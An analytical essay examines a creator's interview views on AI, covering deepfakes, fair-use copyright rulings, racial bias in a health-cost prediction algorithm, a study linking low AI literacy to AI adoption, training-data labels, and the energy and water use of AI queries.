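People are no better than software at spotting deepfakes. Forensics researcher Hany Farid explains in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Has Made Everything Worse* that humans are not good at it. Some publishers have found a large audience for deepfakes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 24 YouTube channels that posted mainly or only AI-made videos about courts and police, with more than 1.7 billion views in total. Two other channels drew over a million views with a synthetic version of Jack Smith, the former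 special counsel, reading scripts about the legal peril of Donald Trump's allies.

Detection doesn't necessarily stop a false story either. In 2025 a deepfake showed Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, announcing car regulations that did not exist. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that influential accounts kept repeating the video's claims after TikTok labeled it as AI-generated, fact-checkers debunked it and it came down. Better detectors would have made little difference, because everyone who checked already knew that the video was fake.

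Harrod told AI6P that fake profiles and channels in her name are very common, and she assumed that someone had probably cloned her voice or face too, since hundreds of hours of her speech are online. She urges people in her videos to resist such misuse, but she wondered whether pursuing each case of her own was worth the effort, and admitted to being "probably a little bit more numb to it than I should be". By contrast, Tom Scott had asked for the artificial version of himself that she built in 2021.

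Six months after the interview, YouTube made it easier for creators to find fakes of themselves. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reports that everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, through which creators earn money, would get a tool that looks for AI copies of them. Creators could already ask YouTube to remove fakes, but they had to find them first. The tool covers only YouTube, so it does nothing about fake profiles elsewhere.

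### Changing the law or shaming the user

Harrod told AI6P that much of the argument over AI art is about how the law defines ownership and how that affects payment and acknowledgment. She thought it was fine to call out individuals who use AI-made video, but she expected much more from rules requiring everyone to give attribution. Yelling at people, she said, is a poor way to motivate them or build a coalition. One person giving up Midjourney doesn't change its training data, but a rule for developers could change what every user gets.

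Harrod warns that people who ignore AI lose the chance to change it. That is a good argument against ignorance but not against a boycott, because an illustrator can refuse to use AI and still follow the field closely enough to know what to demand.

Harrod prefers legislation, though she also called American policy "a nightmare". People can apply social pressure without waiting for Congress. Digiday reports that some viewers strongly oppose heavy use of generative AI by creators, and that creators have adopted policies on it. Hank Green, who co-founded the YouTube channel Vlogbrothers, said that any words by ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy". Fortune (2024) described artists' lawsuits and an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures, which was perhaps their largest collective action so far. Harrod's interviewer said that when she joined the social network Bluesky with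 an AI-made avatar, other users warned her that it could put her on a blacklist, so she replaced it.

Pressure on individuals can work, but it often targets the wrong person. The comic artist David Revoy draws everything by hand and publishes time-lapse recordings of the process. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026), he collected dozens of comments from people who accused him of using AI or wondered whether he had. Revoy says that developers trained on more than 20 years of his art without his consent, which may be why AI-generated pictures resemble his. A boycott of a company avoids this danger and fits Harrod's call for more pressure on companies.

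The Yale Law Journal essay *ARTificial* argues that copyright may be the wrong tool for dealing with generative AI, whose effects also fall under data protection, consumer protection and antitrust law. Even if Adobe had obtained permission for every picture used to train Firefly and paid well for it, the technical artist who lost his clients could still have lost them to Firefly.

### US copyright law in late 2026

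American courts have not given artists a general right to consent or payment. Most of the cases depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, the Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. Two district court rulings the next month depended on their facts. In *Bartz*, the judge accepted training on books but not Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won largely because the writers who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to their market.

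The first appeals court ruling, on September 29, 2026, went against the AI company. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright when it built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, puts the number of protected headnotes at 2,243 and notes that Ross meant its tool to compete with Westlaw.

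Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling helps artists. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the hopeful reading from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Mills goes further and argues that the ruling excludes fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a dispute between direct competitors. If other courts adopt that reading, funds like Shutterstock's will matter even to artists who get nothing from them, because the funds will be evidence that developers could have paid.

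## Bias, hype and energy use: her arguments of 2024 and 2025

An AI system can treat people unfairly even if its developer paid for every item in its training data. Harrod took up that problem in her video on "woke AI". She described the video to AI6P in March 2025 as "kind of a rant" but did not say when she had made it. People who call a system woke usually mean that its developer made it too careful about race, gender or politics. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it had produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

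Harrod thought people often misunderstood where such behavior comes from. Training data plays a part, but so do commercial pressure and liability, because a company wants a product that is legally safe to release. She argued more broadly that no system is free of bias and that "you just get to choose what the bias is."

That claim is hard to dispute for a chatbot that answers questions about abortion or immigration. Refusing to answer is a choice, and so is giving both sides equal space, since somebody has to decide which sides count. But Harrod also called bias a statistical term, and in statistics a system can be unbiased. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, the forecasts are unbiased on average. Her claim is strongest where people disagree about what a system should predict, as they could in her main example.

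### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Harrod recalled a *Nature* paper about software that denied Black patients extra care. She almost certainly meant *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). American health systems use such software to pick patients for programs that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In the system the researchers studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

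The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the automatic cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, as a stand-in for need. It did this well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. If two patients have four conditions each, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $8,199, a perfect predictor of costs ranks the first patient higher, although they are equally ill.

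Harrod described spending as one of the big variables that the system used. Past costs were among its inputs, but the main problem was that the software predicted spending, and it would have done so even without those inputs.

The researchers showed how much the target matters by training three models in the same way to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

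Doctors had the final say over many of the places, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

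Harrod told AI6P that to fix a system biased against people of color, "you'd have to bias it in the other direction". The researchers still left race out, and had the software predict illness as well as medical bills. They did not add points to every Black patient's score, which is what Harrod's wording seems to describe. Measured against illness, the revised software's scores were less biased, though a small bias against Black patients remained.

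There is a sense in which she was right, though. The original software came close to satisfying this condition at every score:

average cost of Black patients = average cost of White patients

A fair measure of need should instead satisfy this one:

average illness of Black patients = average illness of White patients

As long as Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses, no score can be unbiased about both illness and cost. A score based on illness would overstate Black patients' costs, so an accountant forecasting bills could call it biased. The developer has to choose which error to accept, and a score based on illness is the better choice if the program exists to help people who are seriously ill.

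Her wording matters because she was trying to persuade skeptics. She thought people would support more work on AI ethics, and understand diversity programs better, if they knew what correcting a bias involved. Someone who suspects that the correction is favoritism won't be reassured to hear it described as a bias in the other direction. It would be more accurate, and probably more convincing, to say that the software treated bills as a measure of illness.

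A similar mistake can happen in hiring, when an applicant's manner is treated as a measure of their ability to do the job. In January 2025, according to Reletter, Harrod's newsletter advertised a two-session workshop on AI systems built around neurotypical standards. One example was a job interview that penalizes stimming, the repetitive movements that many autistic people make.

### Selling the magic

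Soon afterwards Harrod sent out an issue called *Selling The Magic of AI*, prompted by an article on AI literacy that had, "frankly, pissed me off". In March she told AI6P about a study that found that people who know little about AI are more likely to use it. She was bothered by the advice at the end of the abstract that companies should perhaps not demystify AI too much.

Her description fits *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by the marketing professors Tully, Longoni and Appel. An early abstract, still in Longoni's university listing for the paper, concluded that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". The published abstract omits that phrase, but still suggests that companies aim their marketing and product development at people who know less about AI, and warns that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal.

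When the researchers polled 301 people online, 64% expected the opposite, predicting that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers.

The researchers then ran seven studies. In one, they compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI where more people had AI skills. In the other six, participants took a multiple-choice test on AI, and the researchers compared their scores with their willingness to use AI. In one of these, 234 undergraduates considered four writing assignments and rated their likely use of a chatbot from 1 (none) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Ratings were about half a point lower for every ten additional correct answers. Among 401 online workers, lower scorers also reported using AI more often in the previous six months.

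The pattern is consistent but weak. By the study's statistics, test scores account for about 5% of the variation among the students, 10% in a representative American sample of 1,006 people, and only 0.5% in another sample of 1,000. A company could predict very little about what a customer would buy from that customer's understanding of AI alone.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. The pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to need distinctly human qualities, and people who knew more were keener to use AI for them. Harrod's habits are broadly similar, since she readily uses AI for transcription and sorting but not for art.

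Harrod said that people who know less "tend to fall prey to the hype". But in the sample of 1,000, low scorers thought AI was less capable than high scorers did, and they were more afraid of it. They were impressed by AI without overestimating what it could do. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), an American Marketing Association summary with discussion questions, raises the possibility that talk of magic will make consumers overestimate AI. That may happen, but this result is not evidence for it.

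Harrod also described people becoming more critical as they learn. But the researchers compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and did not teach anyone about it to see whether they lost interest. Stephen Downes raises another difficulty on his website, in response to an article about the study on Peter Greene's blog *Curmudgucation*: "everything depends on how you define 'AI literacy'". The 25-question test covers technical knowledge, good practice and regulation. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the questions for the 17-question version. Harrod's idea of AI literacy includes judging when a tool is worth using, which is hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

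None of this weakens her objection to the advice. If customers' ignorance is good for sales, a company has a reason to preserve it. Harrod said of the conclusion, "that's not great. But it's also true", and she suspected that many large AI companies would lose customers if they were open about their products. She hoped more trustworthy companies would fill the gap. That seems unlikely to happen by itself. An honest company could just as easily lose its customers to a rival that kept making its products seem magical, which is a reason to require disclosure from all of them.

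### Critical thinking, and who has time for AI

Harrod was warier of a Microsoft study on AI and critical thinking. She told AI6P that its way of measuring critical thinking was "kind of weird", without elaborating. She was probably referring to a survey that Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft published in early 2025. They collected 936 examples of tasks from 319 people who used generative AI at work. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had increased or reduced the effort of various kinds of thinking. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who trusted their own abilities more reported more of it.

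The survey recorded people's impressions of their own effort, so it can't establish that anyone's thinking got worse. Someone may make less effort because a task has become easier, or may stop checking answers without noticing.

A later experiment, described in Study Hacks' *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, measured performance directly. Researchers gave two groups fraction problems and let one group use ChatGPT. That group did better until the researchers turned the chatbot off, and then its accuracy fell below the other group's. Fractions are a narrow test, but the result is more concerning than the survey's.

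Harrod complained more broadly about journalists who report on a study without linking to it. She said she posts about this roughly once a month, because the details most worth knowing are usually in the study's design.

She and her interviewer also discussed research showing that women use AI less than men, partly because of ethical concerns. Harrod thought people underrated a simpler reason, that women have less free time to experiment. She had this idea while writing a newsletter about a laundry-folding robot from the startup Physical Intelligence. She welcomed the robot at first, then read that earlier household machines had often created more work for housewives because expectations rose. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made that case in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Harrod's own example was that manufacturers added eggs to cake-mix recipes so that bakers would feel they had worked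 hard enough. That example is weaker, since mixes that called for fresh eggs already existed in the 1930s.

### Trusting a company without liking it

When asked how AI companies could earn trust, Harrod began with transparency and then distinguished trust from approval. To her, a company is trustworthy if it does what it says it will do. She trusts some companies in this sense but would never use them, because she dislikes what they predictably do. Philosophers often call this reliance and reserve "trust" for cases that also involve goodwill. The advantage of Harrod's narrower definition is that outsiders can check whether a company meets it, provided they know what the company promised.

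She most wanted disclosure about training data, which she compared to nutrition facts. She recalled that AI ethics researchers had developed such labels years before, and named Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Meredith Whittaker as possible authors. Raji was in the group led by Margaret Mitchell that proposed model cards, which describe a model's purpose, tests and limits, in 2019. Other researchers had proposed similar documents for datasets in 2018.

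Harrod wanted a label to cover the people who prepared the data as well as its sources. She mentioned ImageNet, a large academic collection of pictures whose makers paid online workers a few cents at a time to label the images. Knowing who did that work, and under what conditions, helps explain the mistakes in a dataset.

She thought such labels had not spread because there was too little pressure to adopt them. Companies had overtaken universities in AI research and kept their datasets secret. OpenAI still published model cards, but Harrod compared them to privacy policies because a 60-page document is little use to someone without an academic background. She thought this could be both honest academic detail and a way of obscuring things. She had noticed the same problem in medicine, where AI programs write up a doctor's notes in a form most patients can't follow, and she wanted a version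 for the patient.

Harrod then doubted her own proposal, because few shoppers read nutrition labels and those who do are mostly on diets. Their equivalent for AI labels would be people interested in AI ethics, a tiny share of the public. She still thought a label as simple as the calorie count on a menu would be a good start.

Her doubt weakens the case for a label less than it seems to, because people other than shoppers can act on one. When American regulators made food companies list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes so they could list zero. Journalists, school districts and corporate buyers could put similar pressure on AI developers. Governments have also begun to supply what Harrod found missing. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and a California law with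 a similar requirement took effect in January 2026, though neither law requires anything as short as a calorie count.

### An hour of TikTok and 100 questions

Harrod thought missing data was the main obstacle to understanding AI's energy use, too. When she spoke to AI6P, she was making *Should I Feel Guilty Using AI?* with another YouTuber, whom she did not name. It came out before the interview's transcript. In short, she argued that companies have no incentive to publish their energy figures, so outside researchers have to make "guesstimates".

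When people on TikTok complained that she was burning the planet by using AI to brainstorm, Harrod replied that they "could just log off TikTok." She said the average user spends about 60 minutes a day on the app, which uses about as much energy as 100 ChatGPT queries, based on current numbers that she admitted were "wonky."

Companies have since published figures that make it possible to check this. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours (Wh). In August Google reported 0.24 Wh for a typical text request to Gemini. A widely repeated estimate from 2023 was about 3 Wh.

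The International Energy Agency estimated that an hour of streaming video in 2019 used 77 Wh, of which data centers and networks accounted for 28%, or about 22 Wh. A phone adds one or two Wh, so an hour of watching on a phone uses roughly 23 Wh.

| Energy per query | 100 queries | Queries equal to an hour of phone video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Wh (2023 estimate) | 300 Wh | 8 |
| 0.34 Wh (OpenAI) | 34 Wh | 68 |
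| 0.24 Wh (Google) | 24 Wh | 96 |

Harrod's estimate is about right if the companies' figures are correct, but it understates ChatGPT's energy use by a factor of about 13 if the older one is. The video figure is for Netflix, so TikTok's could differ.

Carbon estimates vary much more. The consultancy Greenly calculated in 2024 that TikTok causes about 2.9 grams of emissions a minute, or 174 grams an hour. Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), an article unconnected with Harrod's video, gives roughly five grams for an AI query. An hour of TikTok would equal 35 queries by that estimate and 5,800 by Google's figure of 0.03 grams. Google left out the training of its models and took credit for the clean electricity it buys, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, and Harrod's word "wonky" was fair.

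These figures are all for ordinary questions. A model that reasons at length, or an agent that works on a program for an hour, can use far more. Still, the amounts for one person are small. Dazed quotes a researcher, Ren, who hopes that people who know the energy and water costs will stop using AI for things like planning their day. Harrod does something close to this every week. If each of her planning sessions used 30 Wh, ten times the old estimate for a query, a year of them would use about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, as much as one or two dishwasher loads.

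Harrod added that around 90% of a Western person's carbon footprint comes from food, transport and infrastructure, and that these are mostly matters of policy, apart from eating less red meat. Matthew Roling of Northwestern University's Kellogg School similarly argues in Kellogg Insight that companies and regulators should be responsible for limiting AI's impact. This answers her critics better than telling them to log off, because that only shifts the guilt from one app to another.

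Water is a more local problem. Some of Harrod's commenters argue that water evaporated by a data center comes back as rain. She replies that it doesn't necessarily come back in the same place, which is why California can have a drought. Her interviewer pointed out that a data center in a farming region may compete directly with crops. Harrod went too far when she said that data centers are in Republican states with no regulation "of anything", since the largest cluster in the world is in Northern Virginia.

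An individual's share of the water use is again tiny. Google reports 0.26 milliliters per Gemini request, so 100 requests use less than two tablespoons. But in The Dalles, a small Oregon city, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents learned this only after the city had spent more than a year fighting a newspaper's request for the figures.
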